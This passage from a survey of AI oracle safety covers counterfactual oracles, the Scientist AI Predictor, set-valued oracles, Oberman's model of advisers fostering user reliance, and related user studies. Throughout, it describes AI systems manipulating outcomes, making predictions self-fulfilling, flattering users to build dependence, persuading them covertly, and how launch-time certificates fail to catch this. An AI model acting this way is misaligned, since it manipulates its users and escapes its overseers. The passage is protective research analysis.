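Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the incentive by rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. In their counterfactual oracle, someone asks for the value of a quantity, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers. A random event, which they call an erasure, then determines whether anyone reads the answer.

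1. Usually E does not happen. The oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
2. Occasionally E happens, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Suppose S is −(F − o)², so that larger errors cost more. If P(E) is the probability of an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

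P(E) × [−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²]

Here E(F | E) is the average value of F when the answer goes unread, and Var(F | E) measures how much F varies around that average. Neither depends on o, because an answer that nobody reads cannot affect the company. The oracle can improve its reward only by shrinking the last term, so its best answer is o = E(F | E). This holds for any P(E) above zero, however small.

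If people could read the answers that earned rewards, both quantities might depend on o. The oracle could then gain by pushing F towards an easily predicted value or by choosing e, the message that would free it. In the counterfactual design, e can free the oracle only if people read it, and in that case it earns no reward. This oracle can therefore give answers of any length, unlike the low-bandwidth oracle.

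Armstrong and Levinstein's faulty switch also used a rare random event to define a world without the AI's influence. They used that world to calculate a penalty, whereas the counterfactual oracle receives its entire reward there. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle's setup as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. Only the second copy has an arrow leading to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

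The argument depends on the automatic scoring system being impossible to manipulate. An oracle that could trick this system would have an incentive to write messages that do so, even if no human read them.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them.

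Its error on unread answers fell to zero, but its error on the answers people read did not. For example, one company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the prediction, so the trained oracle answers 6. Once people read that, the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The prediction is too low by 1.8. For a prediction to come true after people read it, it would have to satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle will never give that answer, because it predicts what the profit would be if nobody read its prediction. In this example, every published prediction is wrong by 30% of the unread profit, and further training cannot fix this.

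That gap is a drawback of the method, and how much it matters depends on what the reader wants. An investor deciding what to pay for the company needs to know what it will actually earn. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers wants a prediction that people can prove wrong by acting on it. For example, an oracle's prediction that a dam will fail is useful if it leads engineers to repair the dam.

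Erasures also have drawbacks. If one answer in a thousand is erased, collecting a thousand training examples takes about a million questions. People also have to find the true answer without the oracle's help. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work. After an erasure, doctors must test the treatment, or the oracle has nothing to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Nobody loses a real answer, but the result depends on how well that model describes a world in which nobody reads the answers.

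### Other oracles in the unread world

When an oracle's answer is erased, people still want one, so they naturally turn to another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this for the same question. Suppose the first oracle can predict that if its answer is erased, people will ask a second oracle, whose answer will almost certainly reach them. The second oracle answers 6, people read it, and the profit rises to 7.8. Since the first oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, its best answer is now about 7.8.

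People wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if both answers go unread, but the first oracle gives them E(F | E₁). Adding a third oracle as a backup for the second would raise the first oracle's best answer to about 8.9. With enough backups, that answer would come close to 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer the design was supposed to avoid.

People might consult another company's AI, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking about a world in which no such predictors exist or people ignore them all. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model asked to predict such a world may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI having taken over, and its answer would then describe that world. People could instead commit in advance to letting a random number generator decide whether they read the output. This makes the unread case less suspicious, but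 only if the model treats the generator as truly random.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises a more basic objection. The answer rests on the premise that nobody would read it, which any reader knows is false. If the result depends on what readers believe, the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, rather than what will happen. This fairly describes the 1.8 error, though it is less of a problem for warnings.

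### The Scientist AI Predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to remove the incentive without erasing any answers. The paper concerns the Predictor, the central component of a proposed system called Scientist AI. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and a fixed collection of data.

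The data distinguish facts from reports of what people have said. If a company says that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately how likely that is to be true. This should make the Predictor less likely to adopt the goals and biases of the people whose writing it learns from.

Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause once people used them. This rule applies to the objective, the way training updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

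Choosing between saved versions of a system can break the rule even if the rest of the training obeys it. Suppose the newspaper has one version that forecasts a 10% chance of a bank run and another that forecasts 100%. If the editors try each in public and keep the one that scores better, they will choose the second, which scores 0.892 against 0.820. They will have selected it for causing a run, although they only meant to check its accuracy. A consequence-invariant process would score both versions on data that existed before either forecast.

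The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. People can ask how likely a run would be if the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, and the Predictor should treat the publication as an action that changes the world. Training must not send any signal from that imagined result back to the choice of forecast. If people later observe the real effects, they may add them to the data for a new round of training, but not use them in the current one.

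Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Swapping two futures throughout, when the starting beliefs treat them as equally likely, should not change how consequence-invariant training proceeds, because the training favours neither. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Because the set-up is symmetrical around zero, a Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant and pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally strongly at +3. It therefore cannot drive the number towards +5 from both positions.

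It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on the world having enough suitable symmetries. Bengio and colleagues proved that the ideal posterior passes this test. A partly trained network will almost certainly fail it, so they apply the requirement to the training process. They admit this is difficult to check from outside.

### A guardrail that weighs consequences

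The Predictor does not decide which answers people see. Software around it, called the scaffold, makes that decision, and uses the Predictor's own forecasts as a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold compares the probability of H if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. The increase in risk is

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

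where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and any decrease counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose α is 1 and the chance of harm is 1% if the answer is withheld. If releasing it would raise the chance to 2%, Δ is about 0.7 and people see the answer. If releasing it would raise the chance to 3%, Δ is about 1.1 and they get a notice that there is no prediction.

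The guardrail limits the system's influence on one named harm, measured against what would happen if the system gave no answer. It therefore depends on silence being safe, and silence was not safe for the weak defender in Mattsson and colleagues' game. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding carries its own risks need separate analysis.

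The complete system therefore takes consequences into account, even though the Predictor's training does not. If several forecasts would come true, the scaffold may select the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the newspaper, this would probably mean publishing 10%. Bengio and colleagues allow such choices as long as the scaffold follows explicit criteria that people can audit.

The scaffold can also pursue goals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system then compares these estimates with safety thresholds set in advance. The system as a whole still has a stake in the outcome even though the Predictor has none, but its goals are in the scaffold, where people can inspect them.

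### The safety bound and its assumptions

Training involves chance, so even a process with no reason to produce a dangerous Predictor might do so by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the risk of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They proved that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

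Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. In each group, some share would be dangerous if chance alone had produced the Predictors, before any training. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

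The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that both numbers are small is difficult. The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 people, each over 100 risky messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If only 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

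This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is a poor estimate for a real network, whose mistakes often have a common cause. If the Predictor wrongly learned that one style of conversation was harmless, it could misjudge every message written in that style. R_shell would then be far larger than calculated.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. This training doesn't reward a Predictor for being dangerous, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to go along with something it does reward. Bengio and colleagues give a plausible argument for this, but not a proof. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Testers could show that R_shell is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

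The argument also depends on the ideal posterior being safe when used with the guardrail. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this, because small risks can add up across many answers that each pass the check. Even a perfect Predictor may miss a hazard if its data contain no sign of it.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers from the result:

- People may deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm.
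- The Predictor may make honest, uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- Someone may build an unsafe agent around it, or several Predictors may interact.
- Attackers may tamper with the data or write questions designed to mislead it.

The designers also choose H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI.

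The result therefore concerns the narrow but important danger that the Predictor might acquire goals of its own and mislead people to achieve them. Nobody has finished building the design it applies to. Bengio and colleagues list what the step that separates facts from reports must achieve, but do not give a complete method for it. According to LawZero (2026), the organisation developing Scientist AI, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026 to continue the work.

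### Answering with a range

Heitzig's proposal deals with the choice that Bengio and colleagues leave to the scaffold. Heitzig accepts that a forecast will influence people, since that is why they ask for one, and tries to leave the oracle nothing to choose. A fixed rule determines which set of probabilities the oracle reports.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer, which will affect how much money she raises and how hard everyone works. If the oracle answers 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success will match its answer. If it refuses to answer, the chance is 0.4.

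Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle reports the set C. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent when

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Readers may narrow the reported set C to any subset C′ and act on that. The resulting chance of success is always in C, and every value in C results from some such choice. Heitzig proved that a smallest set of this kind always exists, and the oracle reports that one. The empty set counts as a subset and represents a refusal to answer, so the report always includes the chance of success that would follow a refusal.

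The full rule can produce an awkward answer, which for the founder is every value from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.4. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, the answer is 0.1 to 0.4. The founder's chance is 0.4 without a forecast, and it would approach 0.1 if she kept asking for a single number and acting on it. A forecast of 0.4 would lower her chance to 0.31, and a forecast of 0.31 would lower it further.

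A counterfactual oracle would answer 0.4, but the chance would fall to 0.31 once people read it. The range of 0.1 to 0.4 avoids that error but is much less precise, and it leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig offers a version that includes every number that would come true if given as the answer, which produces a range of 0.1 to 0.9. That range is correct but tells the founder very little, and after hearing it she would have about a 0.41 chance of success. When a question is not performative, both versions give a single number without losing precision.

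The oracle no longer chooses between the founder's possible futures, but whoever chooses between the smaller range and the more inclusive one still affects them. The baseline, which is the result of refusing to answer, matters even more. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.4, the smaller range would be 0.85 to 0.9. The threshold between the hopeful and gloomy outcomes is 0.8, so a modest error in estimating the baseline could change the answer completely.

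The oracle also has to estimate what would happen after every answer it might give, although people can check only the estimate for the answer it actually gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. The method could still give Scientist AI's scaffold a fixed rule for handling several self-fulfilling forecasts, if the scaffold can publish a range instead of one number.

### Influence without a reason to use it

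The influence a system has can differ from the influence its training selects for. Suppose investors in the fictional companies start to take predictions more seriously, so that the profit becomes 70% of its unread value plus 90% of the prediction. The counterfactual oracle still answers 6, because the cases it learns from haven't changed. But the profit is now 9.6 instead of 7.8, so the oracle's influence has doubled from 1.8 to 3.6.

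If an oracle is rewarded for accuracy on answers that people read, the change would raise its best answer from 10.5 to 42, because 42 is now the prediction that comes true. Both oracles influence the company, but only the second is rewarded for adjusting its answer to that influence. A practical test, at least in a simulation, may be to change how readers react, retrain the oracle, and see whether its answers change.

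Even if an oracle passed the test, someone could still use its answers to cause a particular effect. For example, a person who wanted a bank run could ask the Predictor what would happen after each possible announcement, then publish the most damaging one. If the guardrail did not stop them, Bengio and colleagues would count this as misuse, which their result does not cover.

Developers could also reintroduce selection by accident. The rule against it applies within a training run, but a company may train many versions over the years. If it drops the versions that users dislike and builds on the ones they like, it is selecting for an effect of the answers.

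## Influence that grows as people come to rely on the system

An oracle's influence can grow while its access stays the same, because its users may come to follow more of its answers. Oberman (2026) models this mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, using an adviser that can only send messages. Oberman asks whether the freedom to ignore the adviser, which is the common-sense reason for thinking it safe, still protects someone who takes its advice for months or years.

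One of Oberman's examples is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The routes are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not find the way alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and the assistant has gained no new permissions. But in Miller and Shapiro's terms, the assistant's authority has grown, because more of what the driver does now depends on its directions.

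### How reliance changes

The model runs in rounds. In each one the adviser sends a message, m, and the person acts. Reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If x is the state of the world, the next state is drawn from a mixture:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives them if the person does what the message directs. With ε = 0, the advice makes no difference to events. With ε = 0.2, the person follows the advice one time in five. With ε = 1, the person carries out everything the adviser recommends, so the adviser might as well be acting directly.

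Reliance then changes according to a second equation:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η(m) measures how strongly a message m builds new reliance. A plain answer might have an η of zero, while a flattering or engaging one might have a higher value. The last factor, 1 − ε, is the room left for reliance to grow, and it keeps ε from exceeding 1.

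Suppose reliance never fades and every message has η = 0.01. Reliance, ε, rises from 0 to 0.01 after the first message, to 0.0199 after the second, and to about 0.63 after 100. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the same messages could never raise ε above 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.17.

### What the person can guarantee

Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves, whatever the adviser says:

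W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

V is the total value of the outcomes by the person's own standards, with later rounds counting for less. The person picks a plan, π, for the occasions when they act on their own, and the adviser then picks the messages, σ, that make V as low as possible. W is the highest V the person can guarantee.

The adviser's power is how far it could move events from the course they would have taken without it:

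Dev(x, ε) = max over σ of TV(events with σ, events without the adviser)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes give to the same event. Like the impact penalties, Dev uses a world without the system as its baseline, but it covers everything the adviser could do, including things it never does.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always pick the hard task. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser always recommends the easy task, the person averages 0.7 per round. No plan of their own can raise that, so their power is 0.7 per round.

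Suppose the adviser recommends the hard task every time. The person gets the full 1, just as they would have alone, so a penalty on actual changes would be zero. But W is still 0.7, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task and the person would follow that advice 30% of the time. Oberman takes this approach from the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. Not everyone will accept that a person with a reliably helpful adviser has lost anything. Oberman partly answers this objection by giving advisers credit for helping in the overall measure of loss, and for this adviser the credit cancels the loss entirely.

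Oberman proved that increasing ε never increases W, whatever the person values, as long as the adviser can send a message recommending anything the person could have done alone.

### When building reliance pays

An adviser does not need to want power to have a reason to build reliance. Suppose its training rewards it for the approval it gets each round, and that approval is

r = q(m) + αε

where q(m) is what the content of the message earns. The term αε stands for the extra approval that comes from reliance, on the assumption that people who already defer to the adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher. The adviser can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful message that does. The reliance-building message earns c less approval now, but it raises approval in every later round.

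Oberman's worked example sets α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The first reliance-building message costs 0.1 and then adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. If each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, those gains are worth

0.01 × γ / (1 − γ)

which exceeds 0.1 only when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. An adviser less patient than that will always give the plain answer. The general threshold, including fading, is γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

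At γ = 0.95, the gains from the first message are worth 0.19, nearly twice its cost. Later messages gain less because there is less room for reliance to grow. They stop being worthwhile when ε reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

which is about 0.47. The best strategy is to build reliance from the start, because early increases pay off for longer, and then to give plain answers for good. Starting from zero, this takes 64 rounds. With the same values of α, c and η, other levels of patience give these results.

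| γ | Rounds spent building reliance | Reliance when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 459 | 99% |

In the model, γ stands for how far into the future the reward extends, which depends on factors such as how long the relationship lasts and whether the system remembers it. The same system with the same reward could therefore be harmless in short sessions but build reliance when used as a long-term assistant. Testing the system's disposition in short sessions would not reveal this.

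The worked example assumes that reliance does not fade. If it faded by 5% per round, the patience threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with γ = 0.95 would never build any reliance. The results therefore depend heavily on how quickly people lose the habit of following advice, which the model does not determine.

### Why a certificate issued at launch fails

Suppose a regulator requires that no single message shift the probabilities of what the person does, and of what happens next, by more than the current value of ε. This rule would not exclude any message. The person follows the advice with probability ε, so even a message that recommends something terrible cannot shift those probabilities by more than ε.

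This part of Oberman's boxing theorem follows almost directly from tying the rule to the current value of ε. A fixed limit of 0.05 would forbid some messages once reliance had grown past that level. But a message that builds reliance without changing what the person does next passes any limit on the effects of single messages. For instance, warmly praising a plan the person had already chosen can make them more likely to follow the next piece of advice.

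The rest of the theorem concerns a one-time check, done before people start using the system. Inspectors might find that ε is zero and certify the adviser as safe. In the example with γ = 0.95, reliance would still reach 47% within 64 rounds, even though every message complied with the rule.

The inspectors also cannot use their measurement to promise a maximum loss unless they know γ. If they promise that people will never lose more than 90% of what they could once guarantee, an adviser with γ = 0.991 can break the promise. A patient enough adviser can exceed any figure below 100%. Oberman presents this as a limit on what such a certificate can establish, and does not claim that every deployed system causes large losses. A certificate that took γ into account could do better, at least in this example, but the inspectors would also need good estimates of α, c and η.

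The text channel does not change over time. The general argument about oracles showed only that a useful channel carries some influence. If Oberman's model is roughly right, inspecting the channel is not enough to determine how much, because the amount also depends on the history between the system and its user.

### Capping reliance

One safeguard that does limit the loss is a cap, a rule enforced from outside that keeps ε at or below some level ε̄ whatever has passed between the person and the adviser. Oberman proved that the value the person can no longer guarantee is then at most

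ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

when each round is worth between 0 and 1. One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) appears because bad advice can do harm in any round, and the other because each harm can last through all the rounds that follow.

With γ = 0.95, the bound is 400 times the cap. But a person's total value cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 20, so the bound is informative only if the cap is below 0.05. A cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 4 out of 20, but few people would keep using an assistant whose advice they followed only one time in a hundred.

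The bound is much too high for the choice between the hard task and the easy one. A wasted round there has no effect on the next, so with a cap of 0.01 the person loses at most 0.2 out of 20. But Oberman also describes a world with a good state worth 1 per round and a bad state worth 0, with no way back from the bad one. A person acting alone would stay in the good state forever. If the adviser always sends a message that leads to the bad state, a cap of 0.01 allows a loss of about 3.2, which is close to the limit of 4. A much better bound would require knowing how easily people can recover from mistakes.

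In the same world, a cap on reliance does not stop the risk of loss from building up over time. With reliance capped at 1%, the person has a 1% chance each round of following the advice into the bad state. The chance that they are still in the good state falls to 37% after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. By then they have probably lost everything, but this does not contradict the bound, which counts losses from the first day and gives little weight to late ones.

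A cap also doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance. In the example with γ = 0.95 and a cap of 0.05, the adviser would still spend the first five rounds building it. Someone also has to enforce the cap. Oberman points out that the members of any institution that did this would probably use such systems themselves, so the cap might not stay independent of the process it was supposed to limit.

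### Resetting reliance

Another safeguard is to return ε to zero at regular intervals. This works by removing the incentive. A reliance-building message takes time to pay for itself, so if sessions are short enough, it never does. With no fading, building reliance pays only when the number of rounds in a session is greater than

τ* = 1 + ln(ε̂) / ln(γ)

where ε̂ is again the level at which the adviser would stop if there were no resets. In the worked example τ* is about 15.6. In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round raises approval in the other 14, which is worth 0.097, just less than the cost of 0.1. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, and the message pays.

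This boundary is sharp, but crossing it slightly does little harm. For the same numbers, the adviser's best strategy changes with session length as follows.

| Rounds per session | Rounds spent building reliance | Highest reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 4 | 4% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the right values for the formula. If a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.05 instead of 0.1, the longest safe session drops from 15 rounds to 6. If each message builds reliance ten times as fast, with η = 0.1, it drops to 2 rounds. Oberman concludes that "The dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." That seems too strong, since a more capable system would presumably be better at winning people's trust and so need less time to benefit from it.

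Resets also don't limit how much reliance grows within a session. With η = 0.1, an adviser that built reliance for some reason other than approval could reach 77% by the last of 15 rounds. A reset also removes only the reliance and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. If the adviser has already led someone into the bad state, they will start the next session there, no longer relying on the adviser but gaining nothing from that freedom. Oberman lists a safeguard that limits this kind of loss as an open problem.

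### What a memory wipe leaves behind

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but in the model the person's reliance returns to zero. Companies can easily wipe a system's memory of its users, but they cannot make those users forget the system.

An experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gives some idea of the difference. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks, and each conversation started without the earlier chat history. People with the affirming or neutral chatbot still felt slightly more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the affirming one.

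Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants after each session whether they intended to act on the chatbot's advice. Those with the affirming chatbot had stronger intentions to do so, but these did not grow over the three weeks. The affirming style seems to have raised reliance from the start without causing the steady growth that Oberman's second equation describes. However, people do not always do what they intend, and three weeks may have been too short for such growth to appear.

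Wiping the system's memory could still weaken its incentive to build reliance, even if users remember everything. The adviser's incentive depends on whether its reward counts what happens in later sessions. The low-bandwidth oracle's design limits its reward to the next answer, and a reward that stopped at the end of each short session would have a similar effect. Users might still come to rely on the system out of habit, but training would not favour messages that encouraged them to.

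### Does building reliance cost anything?

The case for short sessions depends on c being positive, meaning that a reliance-building message earns less approval at first. Without that initial loss, the adviser has nothing to recover, and patience no longer matters. If such messages earned more approval immediately, the adviser would have a reason to send them in a session of any length.

Some evidence suggests that they do. In the three-week experiment, participants found conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards, with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one.

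Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. In some, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of this sort received a thumbs-up more often than average.

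We can't tell from these ratings whether c is negative or α is positive. The messages themselves may have pleased people, or people who already relied on Claude may have approved more readily. Training a system on approval would reward building reliance in either case, but short sessions could help only in the second.

### Assumptions about the person

The model reduces reliance to a single number, although people follow advice more readily on some subjects than others. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that shows how large the differences can be. They asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At several points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would argue for. On four decisions about the analysis, participants went with the agent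 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This design comes close to measuring ε directly. If people follow the agent with probability ε and otherwise choose as they would have anyway, reversing the agent's preference should change the share who pick a given option by ε. That change was 72 percentage points for the four analytical decisions. It was only 17 points for the final recommendation, and with so few participants the true effect could have been zero. A single value of ε would not describe these participants well, even within a single task.

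The trial also suggests that reliance need not start near zero. An inspector who used the 72% figure would have no reason to certify the agent as having little influence, and a cap of 5% would be impossible. However, both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly for its side, so participants had little reason to resist. They might have been much less willing to follow bad advice. In Oberman's model, ε is the same whatever the message recommends, so a driver who follows 90% of an assistant's directions would also follow 90% of its dangerous ones. W therefore probably exaggerates what most people lose.

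The model also assumes that people ignore the adviser's message when they act on their own. A real driver who sees an odd detour suggested might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who cannot, so the bounds on the loss still hold for them. They gain nothing from it when ε is 0 or 1. It is an open question whether their power falls steadily between those values.

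More reliance might reduce the adviser's power if it could not recommend everything the person might do. Suppose it wants the person to do A but can only say "do B". The more obedient the person is, the less likely they are to do A. Oberman therefore assumes that some message, or some random mixture of messages, can reproduce any action the person could take alone. This assumption is realistic for a chatbot that can write almost any text, but it may fail for an oracle with a short list of allowed answers. The cap's limit on the loss does not depend on this assumption.

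Oberman's equation for reliance deliberately leaves out the accuracy of the advice, so that the guarantees hold even if the advice is bad. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites experiments on legal decisions in which trust in an AI system depended on its accuracy and on when it made mistakes. An adviser that had to be right to keep its users would have less freedom to mislead them, at least where they could see the results.

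More advice does not always produce more reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received continuous advice engaged with it less and less, while those whose AI sometimes withheld advice kept accepting it. The effect was only marginally significant, but it suggests that a system trained for approval could learn to build reliance by giving advice less often. A check on the system's messages would be unlikely to catch this.

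The model's largest omission is that the person's preferences never change. Oberman measures every loss by what the person wanted at the beginning, and leaves for later work the possibility that the adviser changes their aims. Someone whose aims have changed may follow no advice at all and still do exactly what the adviser would have recommended, in which case ε would be zero. The model also holds the person's abilities fixed, whereas the driver in the example forgets the way. If the assistant disappeared, ε would drop to zero at once, even though the driver still wouldn't know the way.

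### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could gradually change what people think without their noticing. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in the third group then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

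After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found for single conversations. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument they did not ask for.

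This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, that anyone who uses a chatbot for long enough starts to absorb whatever is hidden in its answers. If ordinary use had made people generally deferential, including about politics, eight weeks of hidden arguments should have had an effect of more than 1 point.

This is much weaker evidence about Oberman's model. The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue and was not rewarded for making people depend on it. It could argue only when the policy came up naturally, which may have been rare for many users. The outcome was also an opinion, which is closer to the changes in aims and beliefs that Oberman leaves out than to the share of actions that follow advice. Someone could follow a chatbot's advice on what to cook, which route to take and how to answer every email, and still hold the same view on economic policy.

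A direct test would combine the eight-week design with the coin flips that Herdagdelen and colleagues used. Researchers would randomly choose which of two acceptable options an assistant recommended in everyday decisions, and measure how often people followed the recommendation in the first and last weeks. Some participants would use an assistant trained for approval over long relationships, and others would use one trained only on short sessions. If Oberman is right about the incentive, reliance should grow faster in the first group.

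## How each kind of limit is checked and enforced

A trial like that would take weeks and would measure reliance only for the decisions it covered. An access limit is much easier to check, because a simple program can do it in a fraction of a second, before the system acts.

### One email, two checks

Suppose an AI agent handles purchasing for a manufacturer. It asks to tell a supplier by email that the manufacturer expects to buy fewer parts next quarter. The manufacturer's access limit lets the agent email only companies on an approved list, and never with an attachment. A program can apply this rule by checking the recipient's address and the number of attachments, without understanding the message. The request contains both, so the program can approve or block the email before it is sent, and it will always treat identical requests the same way.

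To apply an influence limit, someone has to estimate what the supplier will do after reading the email and what it would have done otherwise. The supplier might cut its prices, look for other customers or close a production line. It might also have closed the line a month later anyway, when the smaller order arrived. The request contains none of this information, and the answer could depend on the supplier's debts, its other customers and the mood of whoever opens the email.

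Observing the outcome is not enough to establish whether the agent caused it. If the supplier closes the line, the manufacturer can confirm from its records that the agent sent the email, but not whether the line would have stayed open without it. A randomised trial could estimate the average effect of such emails, but not the effect of this one.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) shows that a program can sort every action an agent requests into one of seven classes using only facts about the request. The program takes these facts from a fixed description of each tool, held by the software that runs the agent. The description covers whether an action moves money, whether it binds a third party, whether it adds, overwrites or deletes data, and whether anyone can undo the change. Sending an email counts as an external commitment because the recipient is outside the system's control. Saving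 a draft only adds data, so the agent may do it freely.

The program does not use the agent's own description of its actions, so the agent cannot get an email into a milder class by calling it routine. But the classes are coarse. A thank-you note and a threat to sue fall into the same class because both are emails to a third party.

### Bounding authority from permissions

Security researchers can limit the effects a program could have without predicting which ones it will have. Miller and Shapiro represent a system as a graph, with a node for each program or object and an arrow for each permission. In their model, effects travel only along the arrows, so a program cannot affect a file if no path leads from the program to the file.

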